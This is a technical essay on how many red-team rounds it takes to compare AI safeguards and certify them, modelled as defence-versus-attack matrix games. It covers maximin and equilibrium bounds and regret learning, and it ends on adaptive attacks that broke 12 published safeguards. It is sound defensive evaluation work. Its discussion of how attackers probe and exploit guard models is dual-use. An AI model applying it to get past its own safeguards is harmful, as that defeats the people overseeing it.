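Garivier and colleagues simulated a game with two options on each side. The better option had entries of 0.40 and 0.50, and the other had 0.30 and 0.35. A standard method for finding the lowest of the four entries took about 6,260 samples on average, 5,840 of them from the entries 0.30 and 0.35. A maximin method with the same kind of confidence interval took about 1,820.

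### Maximin-LUCB

Garivier and colleagues had game-playing programs in mind. A Go program can judge a move by playing random games to the end from the resulting position, and each of these games gives a win or a loss, much as a red-team round does. Their main method is Maximin-LUCB, where LUCB stands for lower and upper confidence bounds. It keeps a confidence interval for every entry and repeats these steps:

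1. For each defence, pick the attack whose interval has the lowest lower limit. This is the attack that could plausibly do the most damage.
2. Take the defence with the highest observed worst entry as the leader, and try it once against the attack picked for it.
3. Pair each of the other defences with the attack picked for it. Try the pairing whose interval has the highest upper limit, since that defence is the most plausible challenger.
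4. Stop when the leader's lower limit is above the challenger's upper limit, or within ε of it, and recommend the leader.

After N rounds, an interval extends √(β/2N) to either side of the observed rate, where β sets how much evidence the method requires. The formula used in the paper's simulations gives a β of about 5 at δ = 0.05. If the observed rates equal the true rates of 0.90 and 0.80, their intervals stop overlapping once each extends less than 0.05 to either side, which takes about 1,000 rounds on each of the two pairings.

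These intervals allow for the noise of an event that happens half the time, so they are too wide for entries near 0.90. A variant called M-Chernoff instead measures how much better two separate rates explain the data than one shared rate. With equal numbers of rounds, the shared rate is 0.85, and each extra round on both pairings adds d(0.90, 0.85) + d(0.80, 0.85) = 0.020 to the evidence. About 250 rounds on each pairing are enough. But the proof of correctness requires β = ln(2K₁(K − 1)t/δ), for K defences, K₁ attacks on the best one and t rounds so far. Here β is about 13, which raises the requirement to about 650 rounds on each pairing.

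The guarantee for the original version depends on the quantity

H\* = Σ over all pairings of 1 / max[(μᵢ₁ − c)², (μᵢⱼ − μᵢ₁)²],

where μᵢⱼ is the entry for defence i and attack j, μᵢ₁ is the lowest entry in row i, and c is halfway between the two highest of these lowest entries. Maximin-LUCB can stop trying a pairing when one of two things is clear: either the attack is not that defence's worst, or the defence's lowest entry lies on a particular side of c. The larger of the two gaps determines which becomes clear first.

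In the example, c is 0.85 and H\* is about 2,091, of which defence C contributes only 49. By the theorem, the expected number of rounds is at most 4H\* × ln(1/δ) as δ goes to zero. Garivier and colleagues regard the midpoint c as an artefact of their proof. They conjecture that the distance between the best defence's lowest entry and its rival's could replace the distance to c, which would reduce H\* to about 758 here.

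### Eliminating attacks and defences

The other method, Maximin-Racing, tests every surviving pairing of defence and attack once per pass, then makes any eliminations it can. It drops an attack from a defence's list when the defence clearly withstands that attack more often than the one it withstands least often. It drops a defence when its rate of withstanding one attack is clearly below another defence's rate against every attack still on that other defence's list. It stops when one defence is left, or after a maximum number of passes that depends on ε and δ.

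For small ε, the bound for racing is about 1,186 × ln(1/δ) in the example, compared with 8,363 × ln(1/δ) for Maximin-LUCB. The racing bound has no factor of 4 and no midpoint, although racing uses more rounds on the best defence's harmless attacks. Racing also suits a red team that works in batches, because all the rounds in a pass can run at the same time.

### The fewest rounds that could identify the best defence

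Garivier and colleagues also derived a lower bound for two defences and two attacks, using the max-min calculation from the threshold test. The least favourable alternative lowers one entry of the better defence and raises the worst entry of the other until they meet at their average, weighted by the rounds spent on each. If the other defence's remaining entry is below that point, it has to rise as well. If it is above both of the better defence's entries, it never has to move, and the share of rounds an optimal test spends on that pairing of defence and attack shrinks to zero as δ does.

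*Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) extended the result to any number of defences and attacks. Only the best defence's row and each rival's worst entry need a lasting share of the rounds, which in the example means six of the 12 pairings. *Structured Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Huang, Ajallooeian and colleagues, 2017) gives a case with K defences and K attacks where one defence is far better than the rest against every attack, and (K − 1)² of the K² pairings need no rounds.

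Solving the max-min problem for the example gives a lower bound of about 350 rounds at δ = 0.05. Dividing the rounds equally among the 12 pairings would require at least 1,600.

The methods from 2016 do not reach this bound. Kaufmann and Koolen calculated that it is 457 samples at δ = 0.1 for a three-by-three game from the earlier paper. In the earlier simulations of that game, M-Chernoff used about 1,250 samples, racing used 2,070, and Maximin-LUCB with improved intervals used 2,400. Garivier and colleagues did not prove a bound on M-Chernoff's number of samples.

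Garivier and colleagues could only sketch a method that would match the lower bound. *Non-Asymptotic Pure Exploration by Solving Games* (Degenne, Koolen and Ménard, 2019) later gave a method that matches this bound as δ goes to zero. Its framework covers pure-exploration questions in general, including game trees.

The lower bound also omits the search for a rival's weak point, as it did in the threshold test. Wang and Scarlett's lower bound omits this search too when a large group is inferior because of a single bad member. When half the members are bad instead, their elimination method wastes samples because it begins by sampling every member.

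### Identifying a pure equilibrium

An evaluator may also want to know which attack is worst for the best defence, for example to decide what to fix next. If the matrix has a pure equilibrium, identifying it gives both the best defence and its worst attack. A pure equilibrium is an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. In the example, it is the 0.90 for defence A against attack 1. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) equivalently defines the equilibrium as the pairing of the maximin row with the column whose highest entry is lowest, so the equilibrium's row is always the maximin defence.

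*Identify the Nash Equilibrium in Static Games with Random Payoffs* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2017) proves a lower bound for this task by changing one entry at a time. If the entry for defence A against attack 2 fell from 0.95 to just below 0.90, attack 1 would no longer be the worst attack for A. If the entry for defence B against attack 1 rose from 0.80 to just above 0.90, the defender would prefer B against that attack. Either change would destroy the equilibrium, so the evaluator must run enough rounds to rule out both changes. Changing a single entry outside row A and column 1 does not affect the equilibrium.

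The number of rounds is therefore at least of order H₁ × ln(1/δ), where

H₁ = Σ over i ≠ i\* of 1/(μ\* − μ(i, j\*))² + Σ over j ≠ j\* of 1/(μ(i\*, j) − μ\*)²,

and μ\* is the equilibrium entry, in row i\* and column j\*. For the example:

- the other defences against attack 1: 1/0.10² + 1/0.30² = 111
- defence A against the other attacks: 1/0.05² + 1/0.07² + 1/0.09² = 728

H₁ is thus about 839, and 728 of it goes to establishing that attack 1 is the worst for defence A.

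An evaluator who wants only the best defence can skip most of that work, because they have to distinguish the entries in row A from B's worst entry, 0.80, instead of from 0.90. The gaps are 0.10, 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19, and their inverse squares sum to 207. Wang and Scarlett's lower bound adds 111 for the worst entries of B and C, for a total of about 318.

The difference can be much larger. If defence A withstood attack 2 with probability 0.901 instead of 0.95, that entry's term in H₁ would rise from 400 to a million. Its term in the sum for the best defence would be only 98, because 0.901 is far above 0.80. The evaluator would use nearly all the rounds to decide which of two almost equally strong attacks is stronger.

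The sums 839 and 318 give only orders of magnitude, because they leave out constants and the scale of the noise. The max-min calculation includes both, and the next table shows how it divides the minimum number of rounds at δ = 0.05, with counts rounded to the nearest ten.

| Pairing | To find the best defence | To find the pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A against attack 1 | 140 | 290 |
| A against attack 2 | 30 | 290 |
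| A against attack 3 | 20 | 90 |
| A against attack 4 | 20 | 40 |
| B against attack 1 | 130 | 80 |
| C against attack 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The other six pairings | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 350 | 800 |

Identifying the worst attack therefore more than doubles the minimum number of rounds. Most of the extra rounds go to attacks 1 and 2 on defence A. An evaluator who only has to choose which defence to deploy should not run them.

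### Why the cost can grow with n + m

A matrix with n defences and m attacks has nm entries, but the equilibrium's row and column together have n + m − 1. For 32 defences and 64 attacks, that is 95 entries out of 2,048. If all the gaps are similar, the lower bound grows like n + m. A practical method is difficult because the equilibrium's row and column aren't known beforehand.

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, LUCB-G, treats every row and every column as a separate search for its lowest or highest entry. The number of rounds it uses outside the equilibrium's row and column stays bounded as δ shrinks. But Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, point out that LUCB-G's upper bound contains a term that grows like nm, which can dominate at ordinary values of δ.

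Their own algorithm avoids this by halving the matrix repeatedly. When there are at least as many defences as attacks left, a stage works as follows:

1. For each attack, test a random sample of the defences and estimate a middling entry for that column, somewhere between the median and the upper quartile.
2. Choose the attack with the lowest such estimate, which is one that many of the remaining defences withstand poorly.
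3. Try every remaining defence against that attack, and discard the half that hold least often.

The algorithm keeps the equilibrium's row because all its entries are at least μ\*. In the equilibrium's column, the median entry is well below μ\*, and the chosen column's estimated median is at least as low. At least half the entries in the chosen column are therefore clearly below μ\*, and the equilibrium's row is not among them. When more attacks than defences remain, the algorithm discards attacks by the same procedure with the roles of attacks and defences reversed.

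Step 1 tests the same number of randomly drawn entries in each column, regardless of the column's length, so a stage never has to sample the whole matrix. Nine halvings reduce a 32 by 64 matrix to two by two. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of tests is at most a constant times H₁ × log(nm log(H₁)/δ) × log(nm), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

The saving applies to large matrices. In the published version, step 1 draws 474 entries from a column, with repetition, and then repeats this dozens of times. That is far too many draws for three defences, though Maiti and colleagues report that their algorithm also outperformed the alternatives in simulations. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that two learners can also find a pure equilibrium without a common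 controller, although they may need up to √m times as many samples. For equilibria that may be mixed, the bound that Jiang and Zhang (2026) prove in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee* still contains the product of the numbers of rows and columns.

### The best defence may still fail

Defence A is the best on the list, but attack 1 succeeds against it in 10% of rounds. With a threshold of 0.05, all three defences fail, so the right decision is to deploy none of them.

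The evaluator can often discover this in fewer rounds than it takes to find the best defence. At δ = 0.05, failing a defence because of attack 1 takes at least about 128 rounds for A, 19 for B and 5 for C, not counting the search for the right attack. These bounds add up to about 150 rounds to reject all three, compared with 350 to find the best. With a threshold of 0.15, A passes, and showing this takes at least 350 rounds. A developer who would accept any defence that meets the threshold could then stop without comparing A with B.

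If the evaluator both compares the defences and tests the winner against a threshold, the threshold test can reuse the comparison rounds but must allow for the selection. The winning defence is more likely than the others to have been lucky, so its observed rates look slightly too good. One safe solution is to run a separate threshold test for each of the three defences, with an error probability of δ/3 and a stopping rule that remains valid under adaptive sampling. The verdict on the winner is then wrong with probability at most δ.

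### When no pure equilibrium exists

A matrix has a pure equilibrium whenever one attack is the worst for every defence, as attack 1 is in the example. The equilibrium pairs that attack with the defence that withstands it best. Without such a pattern, pure equilibria are uncommon. If all the entries were different and in random order, the probability of a pure equilibrium would be n!m!/(n + m − 1)!, which is 1 in 5 for three defences and four attacks and about 1 in 9,000 for a ten-by-ten matrix.

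Real defences often have different weaknesses, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix, which has no pure equilibrium. H₁ isn't defined for such a matrix, and Maiti and colleagues guarantee finding a pure equilibrium only if one exists. LUCB-G can also detect that none exists, but its sample bound for doing so adds up the difficulty of every row and column. In 2017, Zhou and colleagues left open how many samples this case requires.

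A maximin defence always exists. For Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix, the sum of inverse squared gaps for finding it is about 16, compared with 318 in the invented example. The lower bound for this matrix is therefore in the tens of rounds, far below the 3,600 used in the evaluation.

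## Finding an equilibrium when both sides choose at random

A defender who chooses between defences at random can sometimes guarantee a higher holding rate than any single defence would. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix, mixing two defences raised the guaranteed rate from 0.81 to 0.833. To find such a mixture, an evaluator has to learn how the defences compare against each attack, and the number of rounds this takes depends heavily on what counts as a good enough answer.

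In a 2023 paper, Maiti and colleagues worked this out for games in which one side has only two options. After each round, both players see each other's action and the same noisy outcome. An evaluator who runs both sides of a red-team test has this information, but a real attacker and deployer seldom do.

The example in this section has two defences and two attacks, with invented probabilities that the defence holds.

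| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Defence 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the defender uses defence 1 with probability x and defence 2 otherwise, this mixture holds with probability 0.5 + 0.4x against attack 1 and 0.8 − 0.2x against attack 2. Both equal 0.7 at x = 1/2. If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability y and attack 2 otherwise, defence 1 holds with probability 0.6 + 0.3y and defence 2 with probability 0.8 − 0.3y. Both equal 0.7 at y = 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 0.7, while the best single defence guarantees only 0.6.

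### How the matrix sets the number of rounds

Call the entries a = 0.9, b = 0.6, c = 0.5 and d = 0.8. Three quantities determine the difficulty of a two-by-two game without a pure equilibrium:

- D = a − b − c + d, which is 0.6. Switching from defence 2 to defence 1 adds 0.4 against attack 1 and costs 0.2 against attack 2, and D is the difference between those two effects.
- Δ_min is the smallest gap between two entries in the same row or column. The four gaps are 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so Δ_min is 0.2. Changing one entry by this much would create a pure equilibrium.
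- Δ_m2 is the second smallest of the four gaps, here 0.3.

To find an ε-good solution, whose expected payoff is within ε of the value, the number of rounds must be of order

min{1/ε², max[1/Δ_min², 1/(ε|D|)]} × ln(1/δ).

To find an ε-Nash equilibrium, from which neither side can gain more than ε by deviating, it must be of order

min{1/ε², max[1/Δ_min², Δ_m2²/(ε²D²)]} × ln(1/δ).

Maiti and colleagues also give procedures that match both bounds up to logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² term in each formula caps the bound, because an evaluator who knows every entry to within about ε can solve the estimated game. The next table leaves out constants and the factor for δ.

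| ε | ε-good | ε-Nash | Ceiling, 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 167 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,667 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ten times the precision multiplies the rounds by ten for an ε-good solution, but by a hundred for an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The difference comes from how errors combine. In a two-by-two game without a pure equilibrium, the expected payoff of a pair (x, y) misses the value by exactly

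D × (x − x\*) × (y − y\*),

where x\* and y\* are the equilibrium probabilities. The errors multiply, so two moderate errors give a small one. With 100 rounds on each pairing, the estimates of x\* and y\* are typically off by about 0.07 and 0.08. The expected payoff is then off by 0.6 × 0.07 × 0.08, or about 0.003.

When one side deviates to its best reply, only the other side's error affects the result. If x is 0.07 too low, the attacker can switch to attack 1 and limit the defender to 0.672, a loss of 0.028. If x is 0.07 too high, the attacker's best reply is attack 2, and the loss is only 0.014. An evaluator who is unsure of x\* should therefore aim slightly high. Δ_m2 appears in the second formula because it measures the loss that remains when each side errs in the direction that gives it the smaller loss.

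This effect can be large. For the guard model and the priming prompt against Alotaibi and Ahmed's two searching attacks, |D| is 0.84 and the gaps are 0.12, 0.16, 0.68 and 0.72. At ε = 0.01 the leading terms are about 119 for an ε-good solution and 363 for an ε-Nash equilibrium. The second is only about three times the first because a defender who uses the guard model slightly too often loses little. In the invented example it was 15 times the first.

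### Why the proof needs three matrices

The lower bounds use the same idea as the threshold test. If two instances require different answers, the evaluator must run enough rounds to tell them apart. But two instances are not enough to prove a bound for finding an ε-good solution. Suppose one matrix has its equilibrium at (x₁, y₁) and the other at (x₂, y₂). The pair (x₁, y₂) has the right expected payoff in both, because one factor in the error formula is zero in each case. An evaluator could therefore report that pair without learning which matrix is the true one.

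Adding a third matrix closes this loophole. For a small number h, one alternative to the example matrix A raises the entry 0.9 by h and lowers the entry 0.8 by h, and the other alternative does the reverse. D stays at 0.6 in both, while x\* and y\* both fall by h/D in one alternative and both rise by h/D in the other.

Measure a proposed pair's distances from A's equilibrium in units of h/D, and call them u and v. The errors in expected payoff are then h²/D times

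- |uv| under A,
- |(u + 1)(v + 1)| and |(u − 1)(v − 1)| under the two alternatives.

The average of (u + 1)(v + 1) and (u − 1)(v − 1) is uv + 1. If uv is above −1/2, that average is above 1/2, so the pair has an error of at least h²/(2D) under at least one alternative. If uv is −1/2 or less, the pair has an error of at least that size under A.

If h² exceeds 2εD, no pair is ε-good for all three matrices, so the evaluator must be able to detect changes of about √(2εD), or 0.11 here. Detecting a change of size h takes on the order of 1/h² rounds, which gives the term 1/(εD).

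For an ε-Nash equilibrium, combining one player's strategy from each matrix doesn't help, because each player's own mixture has to be close to optimal.

### From normal noise to yes-or-no outcomes

The lower bounds in Maiti and colleagues' theorems are the leading terms of 167 and 2,500 multiplied by constants and by ln(1/(30δ)). At δ = 0.01, they are about 67 rounds for an ε-good solution and 334 for an ε-Nash equilibrium. The bounds are informative only when δ is below 1/30. At δ = 0.05, for example, the logarithm is negative, so the bounds are negative too.

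The proofs also assume that each outcome has normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. A red-team round has a yes-or-no outcome, whose variance, p(1 − p), is at most 0.25. The four variances in the example are 0.09, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.16. Each round therefore gives roughly four to eleven times as much information about a small change as the proofs assume, so an evaluator cannot treat 67 as a minimum. One of the alternative matrices in the published argument also contains an entry of about 1.03, which cannot be a probability.

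Both problems are easy to fix in this example. For the ε-good bound, the alternatives can change the entries 0.6 and 0.5 by 0.11 in opposite directions, which keeps every entry between 0 and 1, and the proof then works as before. If the evaluator's pair is ε-good for A with probability at least 1 − δ, it must be wrong for one particular alternative with probability at least (1 − δ)/2. When that alternative is the true matrix, the pair may be wrong with probability at most δ. The change-of-measure inequality from the threshold test converts this difference into a number of rounds. Even on the most informative pairing, a round contributes at most 0.027, so the evaluator needs at least about 58 rounds on average at δ = 0.01 and 28 at δ = 0.05.

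For the ε-Nash bound, one alternative matrix is enough. It lowers both entries for defence 1 by 0.04 and raises both entries for defence 2 by 0.04. The value stays at 0.7, but the attacker's equilibrium probability y\* rises from 0.33 to 0.47. In any 0.01-Nash equilibrium, the attacker's mixture must keep every defence's expected payoff to at most 0.72. That requires y to be at most 0.40 under the original matrix and at least 0.40 under the alternative. With a change slightly larger than 0.04, no y satisfies both conditions, so the evaluator must tell the two matrices apart.

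| Lower bound on rounds, ε = 0.01 | ε-good | ε-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Published constants, normal noise, δ = 0.01 | 67 | 334 |
| Published constants, normal noise, δ = 0.05 | none | none |
| Recalculated for yes-or-no outcomes, δ = 0.01 | 58 | 620 |
| Recalculated for yes-or-no outcomes, δ = 0.05 | 28 | 365 |

The recalculated ε-Nash bounds are higher than the published one, although the outcomes are less noisy, because the published constants are loose.

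The number of rounds known to guarantee success is far above these minimums. The simplest procedure tries every pairing equally often until each estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, then solves the estimated game. For noise of variance 1 and δ = 0.01, it uses about 2.1 million rounds. With yes-or-no outcomes, it uses about 535,000.

This matrix needs far fewer rounds than those figures suggest. By a normal approximation, roughly 600 rounds, divided equally, would give a 0.01-good pair about 99% of the time, and roughly 20,000 would give a 0.01-Nash equilibrium about as often. An evaluator could not rely on these counts, because they are calculated from the matrix's true entries. But they suggest that the worst-case procedure uses most of its rounds to protect against very different matrices.

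### More than two defences

With two attacks and three or more defences, the defender needs to mix at most two defences. Each defence's holding probability is a straight line when plotted against y, and the defender's best response to any y is the defence whose line is highest there. The attacker therefore picks the y at which the highest line is lowest. When there is no pure equilibrium, two lines cross at that point, and the defences they represent can form the defender's mixture. By the same reasoning, the attacker needs to mix at most two attacks when there are two defences and many attacks.

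Maiti and colleagues use this to reduce the larger game to a two-by-two one. The evaluator has to identify the two defences in the mixture (its support) and then solve the small game as before. The number of rounds the search takes depends on another gap, Δ_g, which is essentially how far the best defence outside the support falls short of the game's value when the attacker plays the equilibrium mixture.

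Suppose a third defence holds with probability 0.70 against attack 1 and 0.64 against attack 2. Against the attacker's mixture of one third and two thirds, it holds with probability 0.66, which is 0.04 below the value of the game. Detecting a gap of 0.04 takes on the order of 1/0.04² = 625 rounds, whereas the leading term for an ε-good solution of the two-by-two game is 167. Identifying which defences belong in the mixture can therefore take more rounds than finding good probabilities for them.

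If the unused defence had fallen short by only 0.001, separating it from the others would take on the order of a million rounds. An evaluator who accepts ε = 0.01 would not need to separate them, because using the wrong defence would barely worsen the result. This is again why 1/ε² limits the bounds.

### What an approximate equilibrium protects against

An ε-good solution does not protect a deployer against an attacker who deviates, as the priming prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix showed. The deployer controls only one of the two strategies, and the ε-good condition does not constrain that strategy by itself. An ε-good solution takes few rounds to find, but it is therefore of little use to someone who has to deploy a defence. It may suit an evaluator who only wants to estimate the game's value.

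In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain more than ε by deviating, so the defender's mixture holds with probability at least V − 2ε against any listed attack. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.68.

But this guarantee is relative to the value of the game, which may be unacceptable. At the exact equilibrium, attacks succeed in 30% of rounds, so even the best possible mixture fails a threshold of 0.05.

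An evaluator doesn't need to find an equilibrium to show that no mixture of defences can pass. A mixture's attack success rate is a weighted average of the rates for its defences, so no mixture can pass if one attack's success rate exceeds γ against every defence. Attack 2 succeeds in 40% of rounds against defence 1 and 20% against defence 2. At γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the lower bounds for showing that these rates exceed γ are about 5 and 19 rounds, respectively. An evaluator who suspected attack 2 could therefore rule out every mixture in a few dozen rounds, whereas finding a good mixture would take thousands.

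Mixing defences can change the verdict only when each attack's success rate is below the threshold against at least one defence. With a threshold of 35%, defence 1 fails because of attack 2, and defence 2 fails because attack 1 succeeds against it 50% of the time. The even mixture passes because each attack succeeds against it 30% of the time. Few deployers would accept a threshold that high, but the same pattern can occur at lower success rates when two safeguards have different weaknesses.

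Once the deployer has settled on a probability for each defence, the mixture is a fixed defence. The evaluator can run the threshold test on it by drawing a defence with those probabilities in each round, and doesn't need to certify the equilibrium. The verdict doesn't depend on how the deployer found the mixture, so a rough estimate of the equilibrium followed by a careful threshold test is enough. That test should use fresh rounds, because the earlier ones helped to choose the mixture.

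### When a deployer really chooses by lot

A mixed strategy requires the deployer to choose at random between at least two complete defences, in a way the attacker cannot predict or observe before choosing an attack. A deployer can do this by sending each request to one of two guard models at random, or by sending a random share of conversations to an expensive reviewer without giving any sign of it. A language model's random choice of words does not make the strategy mixed, because the attack success rate for each pairing of attack and defence already includes that randomness.

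A gradual rollout or a comparison trial of two versions also divides users at random, but it usually keeps each user on one version for some time, so an attacker can probe that version before choosing an attack. In the example, an attacker who has identified the defence uses attack 2 against defence 1 and attack 1 against defence 2. With an even split, the defence then holds with probability (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, which is worse than the 0.6 from always using defence 1. Randomising can therefore weaken a deployment if the attacker can find out which defence was drawn.

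Drawing a new defence at random for every request prevents an attacker from learning which defence comes next, but the attacker can still try repeatedly. At the example's equilibrium, an attacker who makes five independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Finding an equilibrium is therefore worth the rounds it takes only if running several defences side by side is practical and hiding which one is drawn raises the guaranteed rate enough to matter.

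### Games of any size

Exact answers are known for two-column games but not for general ones. Maiti (2025), in *Open Problem*, asked for the optimal instance-dependent number of samples needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum matrix game. No later paper appears to have answered this.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible supports. When the equilibrium is unique, both sides mix the same number of options, so a ten-by-ten game has 184,755 ways to choose equally many defences and attacks, compared with five in a two-by-two game. For each pair, the probabilities come from a system of linear equations. If the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the entries can produce large errors in the solution. In the two-by-two case, the single number D measures this sensitivity.

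Jiang and Zhang give a bound for games of any size, including those with several equilibria. The first stage of their method tries every pairing equally often and solves the estimated game. It then removes one option at a time, leaving it out if the value doesn't change, until it has found a support. The second stage estimates the probabilities by repeatedly solving linear equations as more samples arrive.

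For m₁ defences and m₂ attacks, the number of samples is at most of order

m₁m₂/(ε × min{g², σ₀², σ³}) × ln(m₁m₂/ε).

Here g is the smallest nonzero change in value from removing options, and σ₀ and σ measure how far the linear equations are from being redundant. The number of samples grows like 1/ε, whereas the lower bound for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in two-by-two games grows like 1/ε² once ε is small.

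This is not a contradiction, because Jiang and Zhang seek a weaker guarantee. They want an estimate with a *bias* of at most ε, meaning that the average of the estimated strategies over many repetitions of the whole procedure is close to an equilibrium. Suppose a method returned x = 0.3 half the time and x = 0.7 the other half. Its average would be the equilibrium probability of 0.5, so its bias would be zero, yet an attacker could hold the first mixture to 0.62 and the second to 0.66. Jiang and Zhang point out that a high-probability guarantee would require running their algorithm several times.

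Their bound may also fail to reduce the number of samples at moderate precision. In the two-by-two example, the smallest change from removing an option is g = 0.1, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is at least 4/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 40,000, before constants and logarithms. They also prove a bound of order m₁m₂/ε² that requires no gap, and it gives the same 40,000. The instance-dependent bound can be smaller only when ε is below g².

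The paper gives attacker-defender games in blockchain security as one application, where random network delays and block validation add noise. It develops the mathematics but does not apply it to data from such attacks.

### Learning while the attacks are real

All the methods so far assume a test in which one evaluator chooses both the defence and the attack, but a deployer who learns during deployment controls only the defences. The usual measure of success is then Nash regret, which is T times the value of the game, minus the total payoff over T rounds. In the example, this is the number of successful attacks beyond the 30% that the equilibrium mixture would allow.

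*On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) considers an attacker who may know the whole matrix and the deployer's current mixture. It shows that standard learning methods can have a Nash regret that grows like √T, even in two-by-two games with large gaps. The proof uses a matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0, 1), whose value is 0.5. If the attacker uses each attack half the time, both defences hold half the time, so a method that reacts only to payoffs has no reason to prefer either and uses both equally. The equilibrium, however, uses defence 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker can exploit this difference by using attack 1 more often by a margin of 1/(100√T), which is too small to detect in T rounds.

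The resulting loss is √T/400, or 2.5 extra successful attacks after a million rounds. This example therefore matters more for how fast the loss grows than for the number of failures.

Maiti and colleagues found methods whose regret grows only like the square of ln T. These work for any matrix if the deployer sees a noisy version of all its entries after each round, but only for two-by-two games if the deployer sees just the outcome of the pairing played. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extended the second result to games of any size. The deployer must be able to see which attack each opponent used, because otherwise the regret must grow like √T on some two-by-two games.

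Zhang's algorithm treats the defence as always holding in any pairing it has rarely observed, to encourage exploration of that pairing. It then estimates an equilibrium mixture and, after every attack, shifts the mixture towards the defences that do better against that attack. An attacker who overuses one attack gives the deployer more than the value of the game, and this surplus offsets the losses from estimation errors.

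The theorem guarantees a regret of at most C(A) × ln²(eT) after T rounds, where C(A) is a constant that depends on the matrix. At a million rounds, ln²(eT) is about 220 and √T is 1,000, so whether the new method does better depends on C(A). The theorem gives no numerical value for C(A).

Low regret also does not certify a defence, because the attacker decides which columns of the matrix the deployer sees. If nobody uses attack 2 for a year, the deployer learns nothing about it, yet regret can still be low because the defence held against the attacks that occurred. Zhang's result resolves a question about regret that Maiti and colleagues had left open, but Maiti's 2025 question about the number of samples is still open.

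### Two learners, or one learner for both sides

An attacker and a defender can also approach an equilibrium by learning separately. If both use a bandit algorithm called Tsallis-INF, each one's regret after T rounds is at most of order c₁ ln T + √(c₂T), where c₁ depends on the gaps and c₂ is zero if the game has a pure equilibrium. Jiang and Zhang measure distance from equilibrium by what the players could gain by deviating. They report that, for the strategies averaged over all rounds, this distance shrinks in expectation like 1/√T in general and like ln T/T when there is a unique pure equilibrium.

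These results apply to two learners that both follow the prescribed algorithm. An evaluator could use them to decide how long to run an automated attacker against an automated defender, but they do not apply to human attackers who follow their own plans.

A single learner that controls both sides is closer to a red-team test. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) studies the simplest such method. The method tries every pairing of defence and attack once and keeps a probability distribution for each entry of the payoff matrix. Before each later round, it draws a matrix from these distributions, computes an equilibrium of that matrix, and picks a defence and an attack at random from the equilibrium's two mixtures. It then updates the distribution only for the pairing it tried.

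The duality gap is the sum of what each side could gain by changing its strategy alone. In a game with a unique equilibrium, the expected total of these gaps over T rounds grows like √T, or like ln T if the equilibrium is pure. For a mixed equilibrium, the exact coefficient of √T is known and depends only on the equilibrium probabilities and the noise.

For the two-by-two example, the coefficient is 4.65 times the standard deviation of the noise. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5. With normal noise of that size, the total gap after T rounds is about 2.33√T for large T, so the average gap per round falls to 0.02 after about 13,500 rounds and to 0.01 after about 54,000. The strategies averaged over the whole run have an expected gap no larger than the average gap per round.

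Markov's inequality is one general way to turn an expected gap into a statement with a known error probability. It says that the chance of the gap exceeding 0.01 is at most the expected gap divided by 0.01. To bring that chance down to 0.05, the evaluator needs an expected gap of 0.0005, which this calculation guarantees only after about 22 million rounds. The simple procedure that tries all pairings equally needs about 406,000 rounds for the same ε and δ with yes-or-no outcomes.

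Markov's inequality is crude, so the true requirement is probably much lower. But the method is designed to play well in every round, so in the long run it samples each pairing in proportion to the product of the two equilibrium probabilities. An evaluator can instead choose the pairings that reveal most about the answer.

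## Attacks that are not on the list

Every certificate in the previous sections covers a finite list of attacks. Real attackers can use others, and no number of rounds on the listed attacks can show how well the defence would resist unlisted ones.

The proof compares two instances. Each listed attack has the same success rate in both, and that rate is below γ. An attack u that is not on the list never succeeds in the first instance, so the defence should pass. In the second, u succeeds in 90% of rounds, so the defence should fail.

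1. Every round tries a listed attack, so its outcome has the same probabilities in both instances, however the evaluator chose that attack.
2. The full record of the test therefore has the same distribution in both, and so does any verdict that the evaluator draws from it.
3. If the test passes the defence with probability π, it errs with probability 1 − π in the first instance and π in the second. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2.

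An evaluator would do no worse by tossing a coin. In the change-of-measure inequality from the threshold test, every d(p_a, λ_a) is zero, so the left side stays at zero after any number of rounds, whereas it would have to reach 2.65 at δ = 0.05.

A defence's worst-case result is its minimum over the listed attacks, so adding attacks can lower it but never raise it. The LLM-driven attack lowered the guard model's result in this way in the first example. A longer list can therefore overturn a correct "pass" but not a correct "fail". It can also change which defence is best. If defence A's lowest entry is 0.90 and defence B's is 0.80, a new attack that A withstands 70% of the time and B 90% of the time lowers A's minimum to 0.70 and leaves B's at 0.80, so B becomes the maximin defence.

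### Twelve safeguards under adaptive attack

How much a longer list matters in practice is an empirical question. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published safeguards, most of which had near-zero attack success rates as originally reported. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

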